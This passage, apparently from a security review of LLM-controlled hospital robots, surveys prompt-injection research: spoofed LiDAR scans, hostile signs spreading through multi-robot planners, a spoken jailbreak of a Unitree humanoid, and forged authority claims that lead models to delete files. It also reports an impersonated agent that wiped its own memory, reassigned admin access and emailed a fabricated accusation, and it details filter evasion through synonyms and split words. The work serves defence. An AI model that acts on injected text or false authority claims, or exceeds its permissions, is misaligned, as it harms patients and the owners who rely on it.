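Dorzhiev's third channel is the LiDAR summary that the robot's own software writes into the system prompt. The summary lists which of eight directions are clear and which are blocked, and contains no hostile sentences. The attacker published false scans ten times a second, and the software turned them into text in the most trusted part of the prompt.

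The false scans came in three patterns, with 30 runs of each on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An invented obstacle straight ahead made the robot turn left. Invented obstacles on every side made it stop. The third pattern showed a clear way ahead and obstacles in the other seven directions, and the robot stopped again. All 90 runs went as the attacker intended.

In 60 of the 90 runs, the model did what any obstacle-avoidance program should do with such data, since a robot whose sensors show obstacles on all sides should stop. Only the pattern with a clear path ahead reveals a mistake in reasoning. In the other runs, the model still never checked the readings against, for example, the camera or the previous scan.

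The attacker also needed access to an unsecured ROS 2 network, which would also let them command the motors directly. Dorzhiev acknowledges this and argues that false scans are harder to detect. The robot's logs show what looks like a sensible response to an obstacle, and a monitor that blocks only movements the model hasn't commanded will allow the resulting movements.

Authentication in ROS 2 would stop these false scans, but it would not stop outside light from interfering with the sensor itself. Dorzhiev did not test that kind of interference. False distance readings would probably stall or detour a delivery robot, since they do not specify a destination.

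### When one robot's notice reaches the others

Hospitals with several robots may coordinate them through a single planner. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested what happens when only one robot in such a team sees a hostile notice. They used LLaMAR, a research system for robot teams, in a simulated kitchen, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions. They did 252 runs, but only five for most conditions. Two of the three researchers also worked on the threat analysis of the cloud-connected robot.

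The success rate here is the share of the attacker's goals that the robots achieved. The robots were supposed to put food in a fridge, and the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg. A success rate of 50% can therefore mean that one of the two objects broke in every run.

In tests with a single robot, the researchers placed the hostile text either in the task instruction or among the robot's observations, as if it had come from a sign. The simulated robots could not read signs, so the researchers inserted the text directly, without recognition errors. A plain order achieved 50% of the attacker's goals when placed in the task instruction and 20% when placed among the observations. Text from the environment apparently influenced the model less than text in its task, a difference Dorzhiev's set-up could not reveal.

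Better framing removed most of that protection. Impersonating an authority scored 50% through both observations and the task, and a false explanation about conditions in the kitchen scored 70% through observations and 60% through the task. Longer attacks were harder to carry out through a sign. For three kinds of framing, the average score through observations fell from 63% to 15% when the goal required four dependent steps instead of two separate breakages.

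A robot that returned to its work could still leave permanent damage. When the mug was one of the things to put away, the robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, always before storing it. Checking whether the robot finished its assigned job would catch that failure, but it would miss the 10 of 80 runs in the main single-robot tests where the robot finished both its own job and the attacker's.

In the standard team design, one call to the model includes every robot's observations and returns an action for each robot. When Nagaraja and colleagues placed the hostile notice in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs. When they placed it in the second robot's observations, the first robot carried out none of them. In a team of three, a notice in the first robot's observations affected each of the other two in three of five runs, while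 a notice in the last robot's observations affected neither of the others.

The researchers explain this by the order of the robots in the prompt, saying that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the second robot's notice. That is hard to reconcile with a single call, in which the model processes the whole prompt before it produces any action. When both robots received the notice, the second performed 7.2 hostile actions per run on average and the first only 2.4, so the model may instead tend to give extra jobs to robots later in the list. A test with the notice in the middle robot's observations would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers did not run one.

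They then gave each robot its own call, containing only its own observations. The second robot took no hostile actions in any of five runs, compared with three affected runs out of five in a fresh test of the shared call. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. With the earlier five runs of the shared call included, the totals are eight affected runs in ten against none in five, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

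Separate calls did not protect the robot that saw the notice, which still achieved half of the attacker's goals. When both robots saw the notice, both misbehaved. The robots also still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. After eleven failed attempts to exploit this, the researchers found a notice that presented the attacker's action as part of the second robot's job. Its content entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's reasoning in four. In one run, the second robot acted on it after finishing its assigned task. Separate calls confine a notice's effects mainly to the robot that sees it, provided the robots' memories are also separate.

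### The humanoid at GEEKCon

Fanatical Futurist's blog post *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) has the fullest account of how hackers took over a humanoid robot in Shanghai. Participants at GEEKCon, a hacking competition, used voice alone to exploit the language-model agent in the robot, which was made by the Chinese company Unitree. That robot then infected a second one, which was offline, over a short-range wireless link in under three minutes. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reported the event on 26 December 2025, but the blog post dates from November, so the demonstration was probably earlier.

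Better evidence comes from the security company DARKNAVY, whose researchers presented their work on Unitree humanoids in Hamburg that December. Qu's abstract for the talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, says that a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to jailbreak the robot's agent and run programs with full administrator rights. heise online's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, confirms this and describes several other flaws unrelated to language.

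| Step | What made it possible | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence makes the agent run system commands | Language, and an agent with far more power than conversation requires | Qu; heise online |
| An attacker takes over the radio remote control | No encryption and weak authentication | heise online |
| An attacker reaches robots over the internet | Predictable passwords and a flaw in the cloud service | Qu; heise online |
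| A robot infects an offline robot | A short-range wireless link | Fanatical Futurist; OODA Loop |
| The robot punches a test dummy | Altered control software, triggered by a code word | heise online |

Only the first step is prompt injection, and the injected sentence was dangerous because the agent could run system commands as an administrator. The same sentence could have done much less through a planner limited to a few movements. The robot punched in response to a spoken word because the researchers had already reprogrammed it to do so.

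Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports a separate demonstration for journalists that is easy to confuse with these, in which Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and sent it towards a reporter with its fist swinging. DARKNAVY attributes that attack to remote access and a way around the official controller, and does not mention a spoken command.

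An infection can also spread between robots without any language. A Bluetooth flaw disclosed in September 2025 would let one Unitree robot automatically take over others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) described a wireless takeover of the company's G1 humanoid, also through ordinary software flaws. A hospital would still have to fix these flaws even if its planner were perfectly protected.

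The Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 in which a Unitree robot dog attacked a person after hackers talked to it. Like the events in Shanghai and Hamburg, the demonstration shows that an attack can work on a real product. It doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because the audience doesn't see any attempts that failed beforehand.

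### From a measured rate to a misdirected delivery

For a hostile notice to send medicine to the wrong station, someone has to put it up, the robot has to read it, the model has to follow it and every later check has to let the action through. The probability of the whole event is

P(posted) × P(read | posted) × P(followed | read) × P(not stopped | followed),

where each term assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Dorzhiev's text trials and the kitchen study measure the third term. Burbano and colleagues measure the second and third together. None of them estimates the first, and with no independent check in place, the last was close to 1 in the kitchen and in Dorzhiev's simulation.

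A notice left on the wall can affect a robot each time it passes. If the robot passes 20 times and has an independent 10% chance of obeying each time, the chance of at least one wrong delivery is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The passes are probably not independent, though, because Dorzhiev's results suggest that the same model often responds to the same text in the same way. One notice might therefore fail on every pass while another works on the first, and a low average over many notices would then hide a few that nearly always succeed.

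The experiments also leave a gap because they gave robots few actions to choose from. Dorzhiev's robot chose between two zones, so the attack text only had to name the other one. A hospital robot has dozens of destinations, and its deliveries may involve lifts, locked drawers and a handover to a nurse. The weak results for four-step goals delivered through observations suggest that complicated sabotage by sign is difficult. But changing a destination may require altering only one field in the plan, which is closer to Dorzhiev's task than to the knife-and-microwave sequence that GPT-4o-mini struggled to complete.

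Most of the models are also old. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama models date from 2024, and only DeepSeek-V4-Flash was released in 2026. It followed the false template less often than the others but still obeyed the open override in 99 runs out of 100. Newer models may be better trained to resist injected instructions, but they may also be better at reading small or distant signs. It is unclear from these experiments which change matters more, so a hospital would have to repeat the trials in its own corridors, with the model and system prompt it intends to use.

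## Why do language models accept false claims of authority?

An order from someone who claims to be the ward supervisor raises three questions. Is this person the supervisor? May a supervisor give this order? Is the order wise? Security engineers call the first question authentication and the second authorisation. An order can pass one of these tests and fail another. A genuine nurse may have no right to redirect a controlled drug, and a pharmacist who has that right may send it to a station that closed an hour ago.

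A language model can at least try to answer the second and third questions, because the hospital can put its rules and current facts into the prompt. The first question is about something outside the text, and the model has access only to the text.

### Why a convincing speaker proves nothing

Suppose the robot receives the words *t*. The odds that they came from the supervisor are

odds(supervisor | *t*) = odds(supervisor) × P(*t* | supervisor) / P(*t* | impostor).

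The fraction at the end measures how much the words change the odds. A careful impostor can use the same words a supervisor would, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

An impostor can also have inside knowledge. A visitor who sits on a ward for a week learns the station numbers, the nurses' names and the time the medicines arrive. A question that the visitor can answer as well as a nurse doesn't help to tell them apart. A credential can, because a separate verifier compares it with a trusted record that the impostor can't read or change.

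*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) points out that training optimises language models to infer roles, relationships and authority from language. This helps a model understand a request, but it also means the model can accept a written claim of authority in place of a login. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for teams of language-model agents, tests impersonation separately as one of six attack types, with 50 of its 300 attack cases.

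### One forged record, 45 models

The widest measurement is in Leong (2026), *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. "Self-arbitration" means letting the model decide which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The study was first released in August 2026 and heavily corrected that October, and the figures here are the corrected ones.

The test used an assistant that manages files. Its system prompt included an instruction to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. The memory contained one record with an instruction to preserve the files and a forged record with a claim of authority to have them deleted. An attack counted as successful if the model issued a properly formed call to the deletion tool, which was simulated.

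Leong tested 46 endpoints (named models reached through a particular service), with at least 150 trials in each condition. One endpoint returned only errors, which left 45.

| Trials in which the model called the deletion tool | Endpoints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 98–100% | 18 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 9–77% | 5 | GPT-5.2 (9.3%), GPT-5 nano (29%), o3 (76.6%) |
| 0% | 22 | GPT-5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, all eight Claude models |

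Few models are near the average, as in the robot experiments with printed text. A company's later models tend to resist false claims of authority better than its earlier ones, though GPT-5.4 failed every time.

Five of the 22 zero scores are weak evidence of resistance. DeepSeek-R1 never called any tool, with or without the forged record. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all made the deletion call in some trials when Leong changed how the request was presented. GPT-5.5's deletion rate rose from 0% to 84% when the request was calm and claimed no authority. The model had apparently learned to refuse a particular style of message rather than to check who sent it.

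The high figures also need careful interpretation, because they come from one wording that named the directory to delete. Leong also tried 50 other wordings, none of which named a directory, on 29 endpoints. The average rate was 1.2% under the scoring rule fixed in advance, which counted only calls that named the protected directory. It was 12.9% under a rule chosen afterwards that also counted deletion of the folder containing it, and 20.2% for any deletion call. Anyone testing a robot would likewise have to decide beforehand whether a package left in the wrong corridor counts as a misdelivery.

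How often a cloud model accepts false claims of authority can also vary even when its name stays the same. In one matched comparison, GPT-4.1 made the deletion call in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 1 of 126 on another. A hospital that tested its robot in spring may therefore be using a different version by autumn.

### Does the claim of authority make the difference?

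A model that deletes files after reading a forged record may be deferring to authority, or it may do whatever it reads. To separate these explanations, Leong ran a matched control in which only the record in memory changed between trials. This time the system prompt allowed the assistant only to read files, and the user always asked for a deletion.

The models made the forbidden deletion call in 53 of 150 trials when a record claimed temporarily elevated permissions. They never made it in the three other conditions, which had 150 trials each: an equally long record that gave a practical reason for the deletion, a record that forbade deletion, and no record.

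Claiming to have lifted a restriction can therefore work when giving a good reason does not, but almost all of the effect came from one model. GPT-4.1-mini made the call in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none of 50.

An attacker may not need a false title when nothing forbids the action. Leong gave ten endpoints a casual request, with a reason, from a colleague with no stated role. Each endpoint carried it out in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them obeyed the forged record less often than this request, in at most 40 of 150 trials. For a delivery robot, a polite stranger with a plausible story may be a bigger problem than a fake supervisor, unless the robot's rules expressly forbid changes from strangers.

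An obvious remedy is to tell the model to look for forged claims before it acts. Leong's October correction withdraws the August version's suggestion that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery and obeyed anyway. The August version reported that the model recognised the forgery in 98.7% of trials and made the deletion call in 99.3%. However, it counted recognition by keywords, and most matches came from sentences stating that there was no sign of a fabricated claim. In a repeat of the experiment, two other language models judged 150 responses, and they never both classified the same response as treating the claim as false.

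In a newer set of trials, the effect of a warning depended heavily on its wording. Without a warning, GPT-4.1-mini made the deletion call in all 150 trials. One version of the warning reduced this to 6, while a longer version, which ended with an instruction to proceed with the user's request, left it at 150. Warnings also cause false positives, which would lead a robot to question genuine notices. Under the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion of a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

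Nobody has yet shown what happens inside a model when it accepts a false claim of authority. Leong trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four openly available models. The classifiers were at least 97.5% accurate at identifying whether a passage was labelled as a system prompt, a user message, a retrieved document or a memory. When he removed the labels and separators, accuracy fell to chance. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about the label, but the experiments don't show that this information affects whether a model acts on the passage. The label also doesn't indicate whether a claim inside the passage is true.

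Leong concludes that any limit that must hold regardless of the model's behaviour has to be enforced outside the model. The model has to judge an authority claim from text that the attacker may have written, whereas an external program can check a credential the attacker doesn't have. This argument holds even if the measured rates change with the next model. But in Leong's tests, the deletion still went ahead in 31 of 42 trials when an attacker's request arrived through an approved channel and fell within the permissions already granted. The external program had confirmed the source and the permission, but it could not check whether anyone legitimate wanted the action.

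The figures come from one independent researcher, Leong, who has not released the data. No one else has replicated the results, and the tasks involved files rather than robots.

### A test that the model sets and marks itself

In September 2026, Abbas and Xu examined what happens after a model correctly rejects a false claim of identity. They told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user was one of the model's developers, but offered no proof. All five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each model to devise its own test of identity.

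Claude refused because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would show knowledge without proving the user's identity. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions, graded the answers and declared the user verified. Llama also accepted the user as its developer. The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

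Harder questions would not have helped, because neither Qwen nor Mistral had correct answers to check against. Some of their questions concerned unpublished details of their own development. Each model wrote its own questions, decided what would count as a convincing answer and judged the result. The conversation contained no new evidence of identity between the refusal and the verdict.

Abbas and Xu distinguish this false authentication from a gain in permissions, which they did not observe. When asked, Qwen and Mistral both replied that the verdict gave the user no new access. This is fairly weak evidence, because asking a model about its permissions does not test them. Llama claimed to see private details of its host system, some of which contradicted the actual set-up, but it still refused requests for passwords and network addresses. The study reports outcomes for five models but no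 success rates, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

The model's verdict on a speaker's authority becomes dangerous if the robot stores it in memory, because a note that the speaker is a verified supervisor would outlast the conversation. Abbas and Xu propose that every stored role include its issuer, level of assurance and expiry date, and that no text from a user or a model be able to create or upgrade them. This is a stricter form of the provenance label described earlier, because it records who vouched for the claim as well as the channel it came through.

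### A borrowed name in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which false authentication led to real changes. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse software agents that had their own email accounts, stored memories and wide control over the computers they ran on. People talked to the agents through Discord, a chat service where users can change their display names.

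One researcher, who did not own the agent, took its owner's display name. In their existing channel, the agent detected that the account still had the researcher's permanent user ID, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. In a later experiment, the same impersonation got the agent to email a fabricated accusation against someone to its whole mailing list.

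This case involved one agent and one method, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. The outcome was much worse than in the developer test because the agent had permission to alter its own files and, once it accepted the name, no program outside the model checked whether the person asking was the owner.

The permanent user number was real evidence, because Discord assigned it and the researcher could not edit it. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's number in the agent's standing instructions so it is available in every channel. With hospital robots, as with a new Discord channel, a rejected impostor could get another chance after a restart, in a new session or with a second robot on the next floor, unless the identity check is the same everywhere.

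### When the speaker is a voice in a corridor

A command spoken to a robot in a corridor doesn't come with a user ID, as a Discord message does, and transcription removes the sound of the speaker's voice. The robot therefore needs another way to connect the words to a person.

Speaker verification is the most natural candidate. A member of staff first enrols by recording some speech, which a neural network converts into a list of numbers, often called a voiceprint. The system later does the same with a new recording and compares the two. If *k* is the enrolled voiceprint and *q* the new one, it accepts the speaker when

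*q* · *k* / (|*q*| |*k*|) ≥ *θ*.

The left side is the cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the voiceprints become more alike. Raising the threshold *θ* keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine staff.

Voice matching can work very well against ordinary strangers. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, for a leading system. If 200 strangers a day each claimed to be a particular nurse, the robot would wrongly accept one about every 50 days. If speakers didn't have to give a name, and the robot instead compared each of those 200 voices with 100 enrolled nurses, it would make 20,000 comparisons a day and produce about two false matches at the same rate.

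In the same study, however, cloned voices from three voice-cloning programs all got past the system at high rates. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 that is typical of two genuine recordings of one person. The attacker needed 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech, but much less may be enough. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) made some of its clones from a single sentence, and every clone scored above 0.70 on a different verification model. That is a similarity score rather than an acceptance rate, and scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

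The attacker does not need special skills either, since *De-AntiFake* (2025) notes that commercial services and free models now let anyone clone a voice. Nurses talk within earshot of patients and visitors all day, so a recording would not be hard to get.

Some systems try to detect whether a live person is speaking. *AuthGlass* (2025) does this with smart glasses, whose microphones can pick up vibrations through the bones of the head and the pattern of sound around it. A loudspeaker cannot easily imitate these signals. The method would work better on a device the nurse wears than on the robot, which cannot measure bone vibrations from two metres away.

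Distance can make a speaker's voice harder to verify, even when the speaker is honest. *Adaptive Data Augmentation with NaturalSpeech3 for Far-field Speaker Verification* (2025) describes the mismatch between close and distant speech as a significant limitation, and staff would probably enrol their voices at close range. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes microphones that work poorly around televisions and overlapping conversations, and transcription that is less accurate for older people. It recommends a second attempt, an on-screen prompt and help from a person when speech input fails. A system tuned on the voices of healthy staff could work worst for patients.

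A spoken passphrase needs no voiceprint, but everyone nearby hears it, and a phone can record and replay it. *AudioTrust* (2025) tests how well models that process sound directly can control access by voice when faced with inexact passphrases, background noise and imitated voices. However well the models score, this arrangement again leaves the decision to a language model and, in the scenarios tested, puts the secret phrase in its prompt.

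*EgoMem* (2025), a memory system for conversational models, identifies users in a separate process. Every two seconds, this process checks the user's face and voice and writes the matching profile into a field that only it manages. A speaker therefore can't change the field by claiming to be someone else. The model still receives the profile as text, however, so the profile can inform the conversation but should not be enough on its own to unlock a drawer.

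A newer technique may be useful even though it doesn't identify the speaker. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) describes a model that accepts a command only from the voice that spoke the wake word, the word that gets the machine's attention. This could stop a television or a passer-by from adding to a nurse's order halfway through, but a stranger who says the wake word first could still give orders.

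### What suits a hospital

Badges and paired devices let a robot verify who is giving an order without relying on their voice. A badge reader on the robot can check a cryptographic key that a bystander can't copy by listening. A paired phone or ward terminal can require a login and then show the order on its screen. Nurses at Cedars-Sinai already summon their delivery robots by phone call or secure text message, so this wouldn't change their work much. The likely failures are familiar, such as a lent badge or an unlocked terminal. The hospital can also cancel a lost badge, unlike a cloned voice.

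| Method | What a match establishes | Main weakness | Sensible use on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | The sound resembles an enrolled voice | Clones, noise and distance | A prompt for further proof when the voice doesn't match |
| Spoken passphrase | The speaker knows the phrase | Anyone nearby can learn it | None for deliveries |
| Wake-word tracking | One voice woke the robot and gave the command | The voice has no name | Keeping bystanders out of an order |
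| Badge on a reader | Someone nearby holds a valid badge | Loan or theft; no link to the words spoken | Opening a drawer at handover |
| Logged-in phone or terminal | Someone is using a staff account | Stolen passwords, unattended screens | Confirming a new destination |

A badge shows only that a nurse is beside the robot, and someone else may have spoken the order. It is safer for the robot to turn the spoken request into a specific change, such as Station 101 to Station 103, and display it on the nurse's device for her to approve. She then authenticates the order itself, which is also the idea behind signed orders.

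Patients, lost visitors and porters with trolleys should be able to talk to the robot without any of this. Under the rules suggested earlier for the hospital robot, anyone may stop it or ask it to move aside, but a spoken order alone cannot change its cargo or destination. Even a convincing impostor would then gain little, because claiming a rank aloud would confer no extra rights.

This arrangement can cause delays in an emergency, when a doctor from another hospital may need the medicine but have no valid badge. Letting the robot decide from her manner and medical knowledge would repeat the mistake in the developer test. A staff member can approve the change on her behalf, and the log will show who took responsibility, but the robot will have to wait if nobody is free.

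Even perfect authentication does not settle the third question. A nurse who believes the false notice about Station 101 might log in on her own phone and send the medicine to Station 103. Her identity and authority would be genuine, but the medicine would still go to the wrong place.

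## What do sanitisation filters stop, and what gets past them?

Even a genuine nurse can act on a false notice, so designers check the words a robot receives as well as the identity of the person giving the order. Prompt sanitisation means checking, rewriting or blocking input before the planner reads it. Filters do this in several ways, each using different information.

### Five kinds of filter

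The simplest filters are pattern rules, which search the text for listed words, punctuation or layouts and flag or reject any match. They are fast and predictable, but they compare only characters, so they miss the same instruction in different words.

A trained classifier is a neural network, often a small one, that has learned from examples of harmless and hostile text. It scores each message, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. It can recognise wording that resembles its examples without matching them exactly. But if it receives only the message, it can't check whether an instruction fits the robot's current job.

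A second language model can judge whether the text contains an injection, and it is sometimes given the robot's task as well. It can detect paraphrased injections and instructions unrelated to the delivery. But because the judge is also a language model, the attacker's text may mislead it too. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), researchers at the security company Preamble, explain in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that the company lets customers combine all three approaches.

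A filter can rewrite a message instead of rejecting it, for example by deleting a suspicious passage and passing on the rest, so the robot can keep working. If the filter deletes the wrong passage, the planner may receive no sign that anything is missing.

The strictest method reduces a request to a fixed form. A nurse's sentence becomes four fields (package, origin, destination and deadline), and each field accepts only values from a list. The planner receives only these fields, so hostile text can't reach it, although such text could still cause the program that fills in the form to choose the wrong station. The method suits deliveries, which have predictable parts, better than open requests such as checking whether a patient needs anything.

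### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

Websites had a similar problem with their databases. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL, and early sites built each command by pasting a visitor's text into it. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor could type SQL code instead of a name and make the database run it.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes a command with a blank in it, such as one that finds a station by name. The database receives the visitor's text separately, as the value for that blank, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to search for.

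David C (2025), technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but both methods try to add a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

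David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. He advises designers to limit what the system can do, because some attacks will get through. He also warns against relying on lists of banned phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword their prompts, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

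His argument explains why a good test result is weaker than a guarantee, though not how often any particular filter fails. Tests of a filter cover only the inputs somebody has tried, whereas a parameterised query also protects against inputs nobody has thought of.

Some designers have tried to build the separation around the model instead. McHugh and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from directly changing a program's sequence of steps. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of software assistants under attack, while an undefended system completed 84%.

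### Dorzhiev's two-stage firewall

Dorzhiev built a filter for the simulated robot described earlier. Without protection, the robot's models followed injected text in 83.5% of trials. The filter's first stage uses pattern rules to detect suspicious words, fake system messages, template markers, certain line breaks and any message that names both of the robot's zones.

A message that matches no rule goes straight to the planner. The filter immediately blocks a message that names both zones. Messages that match any other rule go to a separate language model, Llama-3-8B, which labels them safe or malicious. If that model fails to respond, the filter blocks the message.

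The filter reduced the success rate of known attack patterns to 0%, but its rules already included those patterns, so this mainly confirms that it works as built. Dorzhiev then wrote a harder test of 19 disguised attack texts. Some used synonyms or unusual encoding, while others imitated business corrections, claimed authority or made misleading statements about packages. With Llama-3.3-70B as the planner and 30 trials per text, the robot went to the attacker's zone in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%).

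| Outcome | Texts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The two-zone rule blocked the text | 9 | 0 of 270 |
| The judge blocked the text | 5 | 0 of 150 |
| The text passed as clean, but the planner ignored it | 3 | 0 of 90 |
| The text passed as clean, and the planner usually obeyed | 2 | 58 of 60 |

All 58 successes came from two texts. One worked in all 30 trials and the other in 28. The first used a synonym missing from the word list. The second broke words up so that the rules didn't match them but the planner could still process them. An attacker who has found either text has no reason to use the other 17, so their chance of success is closer to 97% than to 10%.

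The 10.2% figure also overstates how well the filter worked. Five of the 19 texts (26%) got through the filter, and three of those failed only because the planner ignored them. Dorzhiev warns against relying on this, and a different planner might have obeyed them.

Both successful attacks passed the first stage as clean, so they never reached the judge. The judge blocked all five texts it received, but this is limited evidence of its reliability because the attacker in this test was trying to evade the rules, not the judge. When the judge's Llama model served as the planner in the earlier tests, it obeyed two of the three undisguised attacks every time.

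Sending every message to the judge might catch texts that evade the rules, but it would require a model call for each message, and the judge could misclassify more harmless ones. Dorzhiev instead proposes a third stage that would compare each message's meaning with a library of known attacks, but has not yet built or tested it.

In an earlier version of the experiment, 10 of the 19 attack texts (52.6%) got through. Dorzhiev corrected the figure because that test had used a simplified first stage instead of the filter's actual code. All four imitation business corrections passed the simplified version, but the two-zone rule in the real filter blocked them, so much of the improvement depends on that one rule.

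### Twenty harmless commands

The filter blocked none of the 20 harmless commands in the test, a result Dorzhiev calls preliminary. With so few commands, the actual false positive rate could still be about 14%, because a filter with that rate would let all 20 through about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The choice of commands is a bigger problem. Each command named only one zone, so the test couldn't show whether the rule that did most of the blocking would also reject legitimate orders. An ordinary hospital order to carry a package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 names two places, and an equivalent rule would reject it.

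The rule makes sense for the simulated robot, whose genuine orders never needed two locations. A hospital could change it to reject only messages with more than one destination, but the filter would then have to tell an origin from a destination, which requires some understanding of the sentence. The filter could also block an order if a nurse corrects herself halfway through it. For typed requests, a form with separate origin and destination fields would avoid both problems.

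### PromptArmor and attackers who adapt

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, July 2025) proposed a filter that combines a judge with rewriting. A guard model reads the material a software agent has retrieved and identifies any injected instruction. A program then finds and deletes that instruction, and the agent continues with the rest.

They tested it on 629 AgentDojo attack scenarios involving banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. An attack counted as successful if any of four versions achieved its goal.

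| Protection | False positives | Attacks missed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.53% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |
| A trained classifier from Protect AI | 28.41% | 22.03% | 18.92% |

The guard's instructions affect how many attacks it misses and how many false positives it produces. GPT-3.5 at first missed 60.24% of attacks and had a false positive rate of only 0.06%. After Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, it missed far fewer attacks but produced many more false positives.

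The guard model's size also affects its accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean inputs. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 75.71% of attacks instead. A version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind. A robot that runs its guard on its own computer may have room only for a small model, so results from a large model in the cloud may not apply to it.

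Shi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which uses feedback from earlier attempts to improve later ones. It succeeded 36.99% of the time against the undefended agents and 0.34% with PromptArmor in place.

An independent test produced much worse results. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) compared eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, mainly answering questions about documents and summarising them. The table shows six of them. The task score combines several measures of how well the model did its job when there was no attack.

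| Protection | Method | Task score | Success of two fixed attacks | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 72% and 56% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | Guard model that deletes text | 74% | 58% and 50% | 92% |
| PISanitizer | Cleaning of the text | 74% | 4% and 11% | 86% |
| PromptGuard | Trained classifier | 66% | 25% and 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Trained classifier | 72% | 22% and 27% | 79% |
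| DataSentinel | Test of a second model's behaviour | 55% | 12% and 26% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | Monitoring of the model's internal activity | 15% | 0% and 0% | 1% |

Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked so much harmless material that the model could hardly complete its tasks. An evaluation of a filter therefore needs to measure how much useful work the filter prevents, as well as the attack success rate.

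The two sets of PromptArmor results came from different tasks, attacks and main models, and perhaps different guard models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Geng and colleagues also tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, where it cut the attack success rate from 42% to 6%, so much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. But under attack, the agents in that test completed 38% of their legitimate tasks with the filter and 52% without it, whereas Shi's team found an improvement with its stronger guards. A hospital can't assume that a score from office software will hold for its robots.

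Adaptive attacks had already defeated other filters. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), reports that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The tests did not include PromptArmor.

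Human attackers also got past all four filters in a contest with more than 500 participants. Combining filters did not solve the problem. Many successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked more legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks a hospital robot encounters.

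The automated attack in that study could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. Someone who tapes a notice to a wall has to wait for the robot to pass, and then learns only whether it changes course. But several of these filters are openly available, so an attacker could practise on a copy first. An attacker who practises on the real robot may leave evidence of failed attempts, and David C recommends logging enough activity to notice them.

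### Pictures and sound

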